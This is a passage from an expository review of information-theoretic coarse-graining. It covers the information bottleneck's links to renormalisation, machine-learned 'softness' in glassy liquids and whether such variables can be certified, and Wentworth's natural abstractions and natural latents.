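Here r_v measures how strongly the pattern is present on the last ring before the buffer, and r_e measures the same on the first ring after it. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ε. Everything else about v has dropped out of the relation. When Gordon and colleagues put this distribution into the bottleneck equation, the optimal summary turned out to depend on v only through r_v:

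P(t|v) ∝ P(t) exp(β ε² r_v ⟨r_v⟩_t),

where ⟨r_v⟩_t is the average of r_v over the configurations summarised as t. The summary is empty until β reaches 1/ε². Since ε is the correlation between r_v and r_e, this is the Gaussian threshold 1/ρ² again, although nothing in the system need be Gaussian.

In the Ising magnet, the spin pattern (Δ = 1/8) retains a correlation of 0.46 across a buffer as long as the circumference, while the energy pattern (Δ = 1) retains 0.002. Doubling the buffer squares both, to 0.21 and 0.0000035. The buffer plays the same role as the noise in the Gaussian problem, but here the magnet's own thermal disorder supplies the noise, and nobody has to choose how much to add.

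This is also why the ordering agrees with renormalisation, in which the operator whose correlations decay most slowly with distance grows fastest under coarse-graining. *Mutual Information of Measurement in Conformal Field Theories* (2026) reports a similar dependence on Δ for a class of quantum field theories, where the information shared by measurements in two separate intervals follows a power law with exponent 2Δ.

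Gordon and colleagues checked the theorem on a critical Ising cylinder only three sites around by numerically solving the bottleneck equations for a summary with two possible values. Below the predicted threshold, the summary was a coin toss. Above it, the summary followed the magnetisation of the last ring before the buffer, closely matching the formula. Most of the proof holds for any circumference if the buffer is long enough. A large critical system is needed only to identify the shrinking factors with scaling dimensions. Away from the critical point, the bottleneck would still find the slowest-decaying pattern, but its decay would no longer give an RG exponent.

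The explicit proof covers the first variable to enter the summary. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method corresponds to letting β grow without limit while fixing the number of values the summary can take, so it looks for a chosen number of features from the start instead of adding them one by one. Allowing too few values can be misleading. Flipping every spin in an Ising magnet leaves its energy unchanged and reverses the sign of a good two-valued summary. But for a system with a fourfold symmetry, Gordon and colleagues constructed a case in which the best two-valued summary breaks the symmetry, so a physicist who saw only the coarse description would wrongly conclude that the system lacked it.

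### The bottleneck as a soft cutoff

In renormalisation, shrinking lengths by a factor of 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as shrinking them by 6. Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, found that the Gaussian bottleneck has the same structure. If one compresses X at β₁ and then compresses the result at β₂, the final summary is also optimal for a single compression at

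β = β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂ − 1).

This is simpler in terms of b = β/(β − 1), because the values of b for successive compressions multiply. Two compressions at β = 4 each have b = 4/3, so their combined b is 16/9, which corresponds to β ≈ 2.29. A mode with a correlation of 0.6 has a threshold of 2.78, so the first compression keeps it and the second removes it. b behaves like the length factor in RG, although its definition does not involve length.

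Kline and Palmer then connect the bottleneck to *non-perturbative* RG, a group of methods that start from an exact equation for the flow and so do not require weak interactions. Physicists often describe a field as a sum of waves, and a simple RG step removes every wave shorter than some cutoff. Many non-perturbative methods instead use a soft cutoff, blurring the field with Gaussian noise, which removes some waves only partly. The Gaussian summary t = ax + ξ is the same kind of blur, so every Gaussian bottleneck problem defines a soft cutoff, and the choice of Y determines its shape.

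In their main example, X is a fluctuating field and Y is a random external force that pushes on it independently at each point. A wave with wavenumber q, where a higher q means a shorter wave, enters the summary at

β(q) = 1 + (c + q²)/η.

Here η is the variance of the force and c is a constant that falls to zero at the critical point. With c = η = 1, the threshold is 2 for the longest waves, 3 at q = 1 and 11 at q = 3. Longer waves have lower thresholds, so they come first, as in ordinary RG. This cutoff acts on each wave with the strength of the Litim regulator, a widely used soft cutoff, multiplied by (c + q²)/(c + q² + η). The two become identical as the force becomes very weak. Kline and Palmer find the match interesting because Litim derived his cutoff from an optimality argument with no obvious connection to information.

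The agreement is structural and does not provide a new way to calculate critical exponents. Purely Gaussian models have only simple exponents, whereas the interesting ones, such as those of the Ising magnet, come from interactions that the exact solution leaves out. The bottleneck also deals with a finite number of variables, while RG fixed points require infinitely many. Kline and Palmer think restricting RG to exact bottleneck solutions is unrealistic unless bottleneck theory advances a good deal, and they suggest using the Gaussian cutoff as an approximation in other systems.

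### The same method with a different Y

Long waves came first in that example because the force had the same strength at every wavelength. Suppose instead that its variance η grows with wavenumber in proportion to (c + q²)². The threshold is then 1 plus a constant divided by (c + q²), which falls as q rises. The shortest waves therefore enter first, and compression discards large-scale structure before fine detail. Kline and Palmer note that such a force is hard to interpret in a continuous field, though a finite grid avoids the difficulty. They also construct a force for which the modes are not waves. One can still rank those modes by how much they reveal about the force, but the ranking no longer corresponds to length scale.

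The bottleneck can also be applied across time instead of distance. If X is the present state of a steadily fluctuating system and Y is its future, the bottleneck favours the combinations of variables that change most slowly. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) applies the method to such systems, where the summary again contains nothing at low β and begins to depend on the state as β rises. Kline and Palmer cite work that found the retina encodes the future of some stimuli optimally in this sense. But if Y is an outside signal that drives the system, the slowest combinations may not be the best, because the result also depends on how the signal enters the system and whether Y is the signal's past or its future.

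The theorem of Gordon and colleagues therefore depends on the choice of Y, which is easy in physics. In a magnet, what matters at large scales is by definition what persists over distance, so a distant region is the natural Y. A network layer has no such default because its neurons have no positions. A researcher could choose the correct label, the network's output, or the activations of a later layer, and each choice can lead to a different summary. If Y is the label, the summary will include anything that predicts the label in the data, even if the association is an accident of how the data were collected.

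Chechik and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the researcher also names a variable Y⁻ that the summary should not reveal. The quantity to minimise becomes

I(T;X) − β[I(T;Y⁺) − γ I(T;Y⁻)],

where Y⁺ is the variable to predict and γ sets the penalty for revealing Y⁻. For speech, Y⁺ could be the transcript and Y⁻ the speaker. This works only for distractions that the researcher already knows about.

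Even a well-chosen Y may not single out individual variables. If two modes have the same correlation with Y, any rotation of the two is equally good, so the bottleneck determines the plane they span but not the axes within it. Reading each axis as a separate concept would require a further criterion.

### Whether training compresses by itself

So far, the summaries have been ones a researcher computes on purpose. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that ordinary training makes deep networks compress in the bottleneck's sense, so that their layers lose information about the input while keeping information about the label. Saxe and colleagues objected in 2019 that these results were specific to the networks and methods used and do not hold in general, as Kackar (2023) recounts in *Neural spikes as rare events*.

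Part of the difficulty is measuring I(T;X). A trained layer typically computes its activations without randomness. If no two inputs in the data set produce exactly the same activations, the layer retains full information about which input it received throughout training. The measured value can then fall only if a researcher rounds the activations or adds noise to them. Activations of 0.31 and 0.32 are different when rounded to two decimal places but identical when rounded to one, so the amount of compression depends on the rounding. A claim that a layer compresses is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the resolution or the noise.

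Researchers were still discussing the question in 2026, when Greenspan and colleagues cited both an early version of Tishby's proposal and later papers criticising it. Compression of this kind is best treated as a hypothesis about particular networks. A researcher can still use the bottleneck as a tool, by choosing Y and computing the optimal summary of a layer, whether or not training has already compressed that layer.

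## Softness in glass-forming liquids: a learned variable that cannot yet be certified

Theorists already knew which variable a network should find for the magnet and the dimers, but nobody knows which one it should find for glass. A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise flows more and more slowly until it behaves as a solid. The time its particles need to rearrange can grow by many orders of magnitude, yet a snapshot of them looks much the same before and after the slowdown. The slowing is also uneven, with most particles rattling inside a cage of neighbours while a small group elsewhere suddenly changes places.

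Physicists had long suspected that the local arrangement of particles shows where particles are about to move, but simple measures such as free volume were not enough to locate these places. *Identifying structural flow defects in disordered solids using machine learning methods* (Cubuk, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2014) used a classifier to search for them. This approach led to *softness*, a score for each particle that depends on the positions of its neighbours. Its developers came to treat softness as a physical variable of the glass, comparable to the magnetisation of a magnet. *Certifying Learned Variables*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), argues that this view may be correct but that the evidence does not yet justify it.

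### Scoring a particle's neighbourhood

The micro-variables here are the particles' positions. One family of descriptors measures how many neighbours a particle i has near a chosen distance μ:

G(i; μ) = Σⱼ exp(−(Rᵢⱼ − μ)²/L²),

where Rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j and L sets the width of the shell. A neighbour exactly at distance μ adds 1 to the sum, and one that is two widths away adds only 0.02. Another family measures the angles between pairs of neighbours. Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015), in *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, used 166 descriptors, which turn each neighbourhood into a vector F of 166 numbers.

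They simulated a liquid of 10,000 particles and collected 6,000 examples of particles about to rearrange and 6,000 of particles that had stayed put for a long time. A support-vector machine, a standard classifier, then found the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in the 166-dimensional space. Softness is the signed score

S = w·F − b,

where the weights w and the offset b define the boundary. It is positive on the side of the particles about to move and grows with distance from the boundary.

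On new data, 90% of the particles about to rearrange had positive softness. Soft particles are more likely to rearrange than others, but the fraction that do so in a given interval can be small. In an earlier experiment, Cubuk and colleagues squeezed a flat pillar of plastic grains. The classifier marked 21% of the grains as soft, and these accounted for 80% of the rearrangements. The threshold for a rearrangement was so high that only about 0.15% of all grains passed it in a given interval, so roughly one soft grain in 175 rearranged.

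The evidence that it is more than a risk score comes from the rates. Schoenholz and colleagues grouped particles by softness and measured how often each group rearranged at different temperatures T. The probability followed

P(S) = exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T].

This is the Arrhenius law, which describes processes that must cross an energy barrier ΔE. Σ does not depend on temperature and is usually interpreted as the number of routes over the barrier. Both terms are nearly linear in softness, with ΔE = e₀ − e₁S and Σ = Σ₀ − Σ₁S, where all four constants are positive. Softness therefore affects the rate only through S(e₁/T − Σ₁), which is zero at the temperature T₀ = e₁/Σ₁. At four densities, T₀ closely matched the temperature at which other physicists had seen glassy behaviour begin. That temperature was not used to train the classifier, so the match is better evidence than the 90% figure.

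The physical meaning of softness is less clear. The densities of the two kinds of particle in the nearest shell of neighbours give 77% accuracy on their own, which fits the idea that a crowded cage is hard to leave. But nobody has identified the full weighted sum with density, stress or any other known property. Freeborn calls such a variable *opaque* because anyone can compute it, but its formula does not show which physical quantity it represents. *Identifying structural signature of dynamical heterogeneity via the local softness parameter* (Sharma, Nandi and Bhattacharyya, 2021) studies a different quantity, also called softness, which is defined from the start as a property of the potential that cages a particle.

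### Heat, density and thin films

Schoenholz and colleagues removed thermal vibration, the liquid's own noise, before computing softness by letting each snapshot settle into the nearest energy minimum. Tah, Ridout and Liu (2022), in *Fragility in Glassy Liquids*, left it in and still reached about 82% accuracy, compared with 88–90% for settled snapshots. The comparison is rough because the simulated liquids differ, but thermal vibration seems to reduce accuracy only a little. It is harder to establish whether the link between softness and the energy barrier is an invariant relation.

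The barrier relation held up well in several tests. *The Relationship Between Local Structure and Relaxation in Out-of-Equilibrium Glassy Systems* (2016) reports that it stays the same as a glass ages, although the softness of the particles changes. Obadiya and Sussman (2022), in *Does fluid structure encode predictions of glassy dynamics?*, trained classifiers on liquid far too hot to be glassy and recovered essentially the same relation in the cold liquid. Cubuk, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying framework for strong and fragile liquids via machine learning*, found the relation in simulated silica, whose directional bonds make it very different from the earlier liquids. However, they had to train a new boundary for silica, so they reused the method without the earlier weights.

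Tah and colleagues show how much that can matter. They simulated one family of liquids at five densities and tested boundaries from three training sets. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Density | Trained at 0.82 | Trained at 0.65 | Trained at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 85% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.78 | 60% | 50.1% | 82.5% |
| 0.72 | 51% | 51% | 82.4% |
| 0.69 | 50.8% | 56.5% | 82.1% |
| 0.65 | 50.6% | 84% | 82% |

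A boundary trained at one end of the density range is useless at the other, but training on data from both ends gives one that works throughout. With that shared boundary, the Arrhenius form held at every density, though its constants changed, with the energy barrier depending more steeply on softness in the denser liquids.

Some of softness's developers found its clearest failure. In *Disconnecting structure and dynamics in glassy thin films* (2016), Sussman, Schoenholz and colleagues simulated polymer films about 30 particle diameters thick, in which particles move more freely near the surface. From 7 to 13 diameters from the middle, motion became about ten times faster while average softness stayed constant. Even with a much larger set of descriptors, neither support-vector machines nor neural networks could tell particles near the surface from those in the middle. Softness still helped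 to predict which particles within a layer would move, though less well towards the surface. Sussman and colleagues suggest that a rearrangement requires two processes to coincide, only one of which depends on local structure, and that the surface mainly affects the other.

Researchers have also changed the definition of softness where it worked badly. In one of the systems in *Machine learning-informed structuro-elastoplasticity predicts ductility of disordered solids* (2023), the standard score predicted rearrangements much less well than the local yield stress, the stress at which a small region gives way. For that system, the paper redefines softness as a constant minus a neural network's estimate of the yield stress. This is reasonable engineering, but it makes it harder to say which variable the successes support.

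### Accurate predictions with the wrong barrier

The true barrier in a real liquid is not known, so Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024) built a toy model in which they set it themselves (*Machine learning that predicts well may not learn the correct physical descriptions*). Each particle had 14 random descriptors, of which ten determined its barrier and four had no effect. The particle moved with a probability that depended on the barrier and the temperature. The researchers then applied the softness procedure.

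With a million training examples, the inferred barriers matched the true ones. With a thousand, they were nearly 15% too small, even though the classifier was still 94% accurate, one point below the best it could reach. The Arrhenius plots were straight in both cases, so neither of the usual checks, classifier accuracy and a straight Arrhenius plot, revealed the error.

More data did not always help. When Swain and colleagues replaced the four idle descriptors with ten calculated from the real causes, the inferred barriers stayed too small even with a million examples, because the classifier gave weight to the derived descriptors. The 166 descriptors for the simulated liquid also overlap heavily, and its training set had 12,000 examples. Swain and colleagues propose dropping the least important descriptors one at a time and keeping the set for which the inferred barriers vary most. A score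 that misses part of the true barrier also misses part of its variation, so more variation means a better score. In the toy model, this procedure recovered the correct number of descriptors.

### Freeborn's definitions

Freeborn starts with a candidate variable and the relation by which it is supposed to govern some larger-scale behaviour, which for softness is the barrier relation. He divides possible changes to a system into *relevant* ones, which may alter the relation, and *irrelevant* ones, which should leave it intact according to the domain's physical theory. A change can be an intervention on the system, a shift in background conditions, or a move to a different material.

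The candidate is an *effective variable* if its relation holds under every irrelevant change, and a *proxy* otherwise. The variable itself may change, as magnetisation does when a magnet is heated, as long as the relation holds. The variable is *certified* when there is good reason to believe that the relation holds across the whole range of irrelevant changes, and that range was fixed independently of the evidence that the relation holds.

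Whether a variable is effective or a proxy therefore depends on the physical system, whereas its certification depends on what researchers have established. A variable can be effective without being certified, and a proxy can look certified until someone finds a change under which it fails.

Freeborn holds that the coarse variable learned for the Ising magnet passes the test. Renormalisation theory fixes which changes to the system are irrelevant, and these include changing the shape of the grid or adding weak short-range couplings, but not changing the dimension or the symmetry. The theorem of Gordon and colleagues explains why a network trained to predict a distant region should pick out the variable that dominates at long range. The method also reproduces the known results for the Ising exponent and the dimers. None of this requires recognising the learned rule as a majority vote, so Freeborn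 concludes that physicists can certify a variable before they know what it is.

The Ising exponent supports this case least, because it does not depend on the choice of block variable, and Freeborn grants that the estimate would not be enough alone. The dimer result is a better check, because the scaling dimension there is a property of the learned variable itself. Most of the support comes from the theorem and from renormalisation theory, and glass physics has no counterpart to either.

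Softness fails at the first step because physicists have not agreed on which changes to a glass are irrelevant. Pica Ciamarra (2026) reviews the rival theories in *The Glass Transition*, and they fit much the same data. Some trace the slowdown to a shrinking number of possible arrangements, some to the elastic energy needed to push neighbours aside, and others to *facilitation*, in which one rearrangement makes others nearby more likely. He counts softness among the evidence that local structure may influence where particles rearrange and how much energy this takes, but adds that such correlations "do not by themselves specify the barrier".

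### Uncertified does not mean proxy

To show that softness is a proxy, someone would have to find an irrelevant change that breaks the barrier relation. Thin films, where the relation fails, would be such a case if rearrangement depended only on local structure, because a surface ten diameters away would then be irrelevant. But if stress or mobility can spread from the surface, the surface is relevant and the failure isn't evidence that softness is a proxy. The simulations don't show which description is right.

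The toy model doesn't show it either, because adding redundant descriptors tests the learning procedure and changes nothing in the liquid. Freeborn concludes that we should suspend judgement about softness, which is different from treating it as merely predictive.

### Why the range must come first

The requirement of independence prevents circular reasoning. If researchers define the irrelevant changes as those that leave the relation between their variable and its target intact, every variable passes. The boundaries trained at densities 0.82 and 0.65 are each effective if only densities near their own count, although each does no better than chance near the other's density. Even the parity of a bit string, which random noise destroys, is perfectly robust if the only permitted noise flips bits two at a time.

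Any noise test for macro-variables has the same problem, because whoever picks the noise decides what may vary. Levene and Harris, for example, left categories such as gender unchanged.

A universality class avoids this circularity because physicists can specify its members either by features such as dimension, symmetry and the range of the interactions, or by the fixed point to which they flow. Physicists can test the claim that both descriptions apply to the same systems. They can check an alloy's symmetry before anyone measures its critical exponents, and the measurement could then prove the claim wrong.

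Physicists learned which features belong on the list by seeing which ones affect critical behaviour, so one might object that this only hides the circularity. Freeborn replies that the list's origin doesn't matter as long as researchers can now check a new system's features without first observing the behaviour they want to predict. That seems right, because predictions based on the list can still turn out wrong for the next system.

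### Fields without a universality class

Most sciences have no fixed points, but Freeborn argues that an ordinary theory can also set the range if it has support independent of the learned variable's record and researchers state the range before they test it. Such a certificate rests on a record of varied and risky predictions. It is weaker because no shared flow explains why the relation should extend to untested cases.

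This reply keeps the standard from being impossible to meet, but it leaves open how much independent support a theory needs. Each of the main glass theories has a good deal of independent support, and they still disagree about what controls the barrier. Pica Ciamarra warns that there may be no single mechanism behind all glasses. Researchers would then have to set the range separately for each liquid, and a certificate for one liquid would be little evidence about the next.

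The definitions can also seem too blunt, since a single failure turns a variable into a proxy even if it works almost everywhere. Freeborn allows for this by making the verdict relative to a domain, so softness could be effective in a theory of bulk liquids and a proxy in a theory of all glasses. But restricting the domain to bulk liquids after softness has failed in films is the kind of retrospective change he forbids. The restriction is legitimate only if a theory explains on other grounds why a surface should matter.

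His treatment of retraining raises a similar difficulty. He requires only a family of formulas that play the same role, not one formula for every material. Without that allowance, softness would have failed as soon as the weights for one liquid did not fit the next. But retraining can also hide failures, as it did across the five densities. A fair test would need rules, set beforehand, for what may be refitted.

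Softness has now passed tests in grains, silica and ageing glasses, and a more practical objection is that enough such tests should settle the matter. Freeborn replies that they add to the observed cases without showing which untested changes should be harmless. Even a large number of these tests would not have led anyone to expect the problem with the films.

### What would certify softness

Freeborn sees two possible routes to certifying softness. Physicists might find a fixed-point theory of glass, though the temperatures at which some theories place a true transition are out of experimental reach. Or they might build softness into a theory of how particles move. *Building a "trap model" of glassy dynamics from a local structural predictor* (Ridout, Tah and Liu, 2023) begins to do this with a model in which each particle's softness sets its energy barrier and changes independently of its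 neighbours' softness. To count towards a certificate, such a theory would have to state in advance that, for example, a change of density preserves the form of the barrier relation, derive a new prediction from that claim, and have the prediction confirmed. Freeborn considers the model the right kind of evidence, but its developers are still revising it, and failures can't count against a theory's claimed range if the theory is revised after each one.

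Pica Ciamarra describes a way to measure the barrier without using softness. Researchers let a liquid settle at one temperature, T_a, and then switch it abruptly to another, T_b. Until the structure adapts, the relaxation time should be t₀ exp[E(T_a)/T_b], where t₀ is a microscopic time. They repeat this for several values of T_b and plot the logarithm of the relaxation time against 1/T_b. The slope is the barrier E(T_a). So far, physicists have done this for one simulated liquid. The result is an average over the whole liquid, so it could not confirm the barrier of any single particle. It could still expose a systematic error like the 15% error in the toy model.

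## Natural abstractions: the information that remains far away

Physicists cannot certify softness because they have no agreed theory of which changes to a glass are irrelevant. John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher, has proposed a test that needs no theory of the particular system. Under this test, a detail is irrelevant if it has no predictable effect far away. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), he argues that a good summary of any part of the world keeps the information that bears on distant parts and discards the rest. Effects reach a distant place only through everything in between, where noise wipes out most of the detail.

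One of Wentworth's examples is a box of gas, isolated from its surroundings. Each collision between molecules magnifies small uncertainties about their positions and speeds, so a detailed snapshot soon becomes useless for predicting where any molecule will be. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, and these three numbers are all anyone needs to predict the gas much later. They are equivalent to the temperature, density and pressure that engineers use. "Far away" here means later in time, but Wentworth applies the same reasoning to distance in space.

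To define a summary, he assigns each variable X a set of nearby variables. A function f(X) is a good enough summary if, for all the variables outside that set,

P(X_far | X) = P(X_far | f(X)).

Y in the information bottleneck is everything far away. He also proposed a causal version, in which changing X without changing f(X) must make no difference to distant variables, even if someone also intervenes on those variables. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can change her route through San Francisco without affecting her plans for Los Angeles, as long as she reaches the same highway at the same time. The theorems that followed cover only prediction, so they cannot show that a variable is a cause.

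Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that many different minds and machines will settle on the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) splits this into a claim about learning, that many cognitive systems acquire similar abstractions, and a mathematical claim, that these abstractions are functions of information that the world conserves or stores in many places at once. A mouse fleeing a cat has to track the cat's position and direction but can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise destroys any effect of the hairs before it reaches the mouse. The same would hold for an animal with quite different aims.

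### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the spread of information through the physical world to the party game telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and errors build up. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates a region from everything else, so that once we know the blanket, the inside provides no further information about the outside. Nested blankets M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, such as successive layers of air around a hot toaster, form a *Markov chain*, in which each blanket depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

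The theorem concerns what a distant blanket Mₙ reveals about M₀. It assumes that the blankets form a Markov chain and that M₁ holds a finite amount of information about M₀. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A sequence that only falls and cannot go below zero must approach a limit, so the loss at each step shrinks towards nothing.

The rest of the argument works out what a step without loss looks like. The loss between M₁ and M₂ equals I(M₀;M₁|M₂), which is the information that M₁ adds about M₀ once we know M₂. If that is zero, then P(M₀|m₁,m₂) = P(M₀|m₂). Because M₂ depends on M₀ only through M₁, it is also true that P(M₀|m₁,m₂) = P(M₀|m₁). Hence

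P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂)

for every pair of values that can occur together. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states this as a lemma for variables with finitely many values. The best prediction of M₀ is therefore a quantity that we can compute exactly from either blanket. Wentworth calls such an exact link a *deterministic constraint*, and he concludes that only these constraints carry information over long distances.

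Suppose the message is two bits, and each player passes on one of them exactly but gets the other wrong 5% of the time. The information about the unreliable bit falls from 1 bit to 0.71 after one step, 0.09 after ten and 0.00002 after fifty, while the other bit stays intact. Systematic distortion doesn't lose information in this way. The air some distance from the toaster is cooler than the toaster, but anyone who knows how much cooler can correct for the difference.

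The constraint needs to be exact only in the limit, and Wentworth gives an example in which no step is exact. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old pieces each time. Every cut adds an independent error with variance σ². After 20 rounds, the error in a single string's length has variance 20σ². The error in the average length of all 1,048,576 strings has variance just under σ², because round n adds only σ²/2ⁿ. Information about the original length therefore survives indefinitely in the average, though not in any individual string, and part of it is lost in the first few rounds.

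A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics nearly tautological. The quantity that survives is just the conditional distribution of M₀, and the theorem adds that finite information can't shrink by a fixed amount forever. The theorem does not show how to find a quantity as convenient as temperature. It also holds M₀ fixed while the distance grows, so it does not prove that one summary of a region is enough to predict everything far from it.

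### Natural latents

The summary can depend on the sequence of blankets. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) avoids this dependence by working with separate parts of a system, such as X₁ and X₂, and looking for a variable Λ that meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each part determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0, where H(Λ|X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know X₁.

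A *latent* is a variable that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain the observed data. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. In practice, both conditions hold only up to a small error, measured in bits.

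| Parts | Candidate Λ | Does it make the parts independent? | Can we recover it from each part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two distant chunks of gas in equilibrium | Temperature | Nearly | Nearly |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias | The bias | Yes | To within about 0.016 |
| The same two batches | The more common side in the first batch | No | Nearly |
| Three single flips of the same coin | The bias | Yes | No |
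| Two halves of a string of independent bits | The majority of the whole string | No | No |

The result in the last row differs from that of the noise test, which gave the majority value of independent bits a fairly high score. Independent parts share no information, so their only natural latent is a constant.

Redundancy is a form of noise robustness. Suppose Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If we lose X₁, we can still compute Λ from X₂. If we replace X₁ with a new value, drawn at random from the values it could have given X₂, the new value must also satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), because any value that violates the equation has probability zero. Λ therefore stays the same after any number of such replacements, although everything else about X₁ may change.

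Wentworth had earlier used this resampling to define abstractions. The procedure redraws a system's variables one at a time, each conditional on all the others, and the abstraction is the information about the starting state that remains in the long run. A gear's rotation speed survives because it can be measured from any small patch of the gear, while the exact velocity of one atom is lost.

However, redrawing one variable at a time is too lenient a test. The coupled spin pairs that Koch-Janusz and Ringel added to their dimer system would pass if the two spins always matched, because each spin could be recovered from the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner recommend redrawing several variables at once, so that only information present in many places survives. The researcher must then decide how many to redraw, which again means choosing the noise.

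Redundancy also does not protect a variable against noise that affects every part at once. Take two random 101-bit strings that have the same parity but are otherwise unrelated. The parity is an exact natural latent, since each string determines it and the strings share no other information. It survives the loss of either string, but flipping 5% of the bits in both destroys it.

Exact natural latents are also rare. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 1.2 bits of information, yet no quantity except a constant can be computed exactly from each one separately. The coin's bias has a milder version of this problem. If we specify the bias to many decimal places, it makes the two batches independent, but we can't recover all those digits from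 either batch. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves the batches slightly correlated.

### When one agent's variable translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to ask when two agents who think in different terms can be sure of understanding each other. Alice and Bob both divide the world into the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every outcome. Each also has a latent that explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so both latents satisfy mediation. Bob's latent has no other restrictions.

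The theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

For the "if" direction, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

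For the "only if" direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ can't change what we believe about X₁. He could equally use X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each of X₁ and X₂ must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so the two contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest variable that explains everything the parts share, and the largest that one can recover from every part. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect systems with limited memory or unreliable inputs to settle on natural latents where they exist. The theorem doesn't prove this expectation, which is an intuition about learning.

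When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about the redundant variable given the mediating one is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a coin whose bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The redundant variable is the side that comes up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Seeing another 1,000 flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that side, almost all of it from nearly fair coins. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero, and knowing the bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about which side came up more often.

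The bound weakens as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, treating each roll as a part gives a poor guarantee, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500. A favourable result can therefore depend on how someone groups the data.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already objected that information theory ignores how a system encodes information. A good encryption scheme preserves every bit of a message, so the encrypted text is a perfect translation in the theorem's sense, but nobody without the key can read it. If Bob's latent contained Alice's only in a similarly unreadable form, the theorem would still hold but would be of no practical use to her.

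### An experiment on a random network

In 2021 Wentworth tested the idea of information at a distance on a simulated world simple enough to analyse with matrix algebra. The world had 50,000 variables, placed on a plane and joined to their neighbours by a Delaunay triangulation, which connects scattered points into a mesh of triangles. Each variable was a weighted sum of the neighbours that fed into it, plus independent Gaussian noise.

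He drew the weights at random with a variance of ⅔. With much smaller weights, noise would wipe out all information over a distance, and with much larger ones a single pattern would dominate the whole network. Both cases are easy to summarise, so he chose weights at the boundary between them, much as a physicist might study a magnet at its critical temperature.

Wentworth then picked three neighbourhoods at random, each with a little over 100 variables. For a pair of neighbourhoods, he calculated the covariance of every variable in one with every variable in the other. A singular value decomposition turns this table of covariances into pairs of weighted sums, one from each neighbourhood, ordered by how strongly they vary together. The number of pairs with a strength above zero is the number of summary variables needed to predict the second neighbourhood from the first.

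For neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables, the number of summary variables needed was at most seven and probably about three. Replacing the second neighbourhood with a third gave at most eight and again probably three. The first neighbourhood's two strongest summary variables were almost the same for both distant regions, with correlations of about 0.996, as the hypothesis predicts.

When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, the number of variables on its edge grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat. This suggests that the summary is not just a list of the edge variables, even though they separate the inside from the outside. He also tried random networks without a spatial layout, where any two variables are only a few steps apart. In those networks, the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables and matched only some of the time.

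The exact count of three is somewhat uncertain. Wentworth reported that other runs usually gave between two and five variables. He treated strengths below about a hundred-millionth of the largest as rounding error, so he could have missed weaker links. He also ranked the summaries by covariance, which favours sums with a large spread, whereas the Gaussian bottleneck ranks them by correlation. A more basic limit is that the experiment involved no learning. It showed that one kind of artificial world has compact summaries, but not that a trained network would find them.

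Wentworth hoped to develop the linear method into a general tool for finding abstractions, but Chan, Lang and Jenner report that this did not work out. He later described two more experiments that he had not written up. The first tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and mostly failed. The second, a search for local abstractions in an image-generating network, went well.

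### How far the theorems support the hypothesis

Chan, Lang and Jenner find the shortage of experiments worrying because Wentworth himself considers the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. Nearly two years after he announced a project to test it, they could find no major tests. Wentworth said progress towards experiments had been slower than he expected, though not enough to worry him much. Chan, Lang and Jenner think ordinary research on the insides of networks already provides better evidence, which they describe as mixed. For example, image classifiers often develop similar features, but networks trained on some algebraic tasks learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

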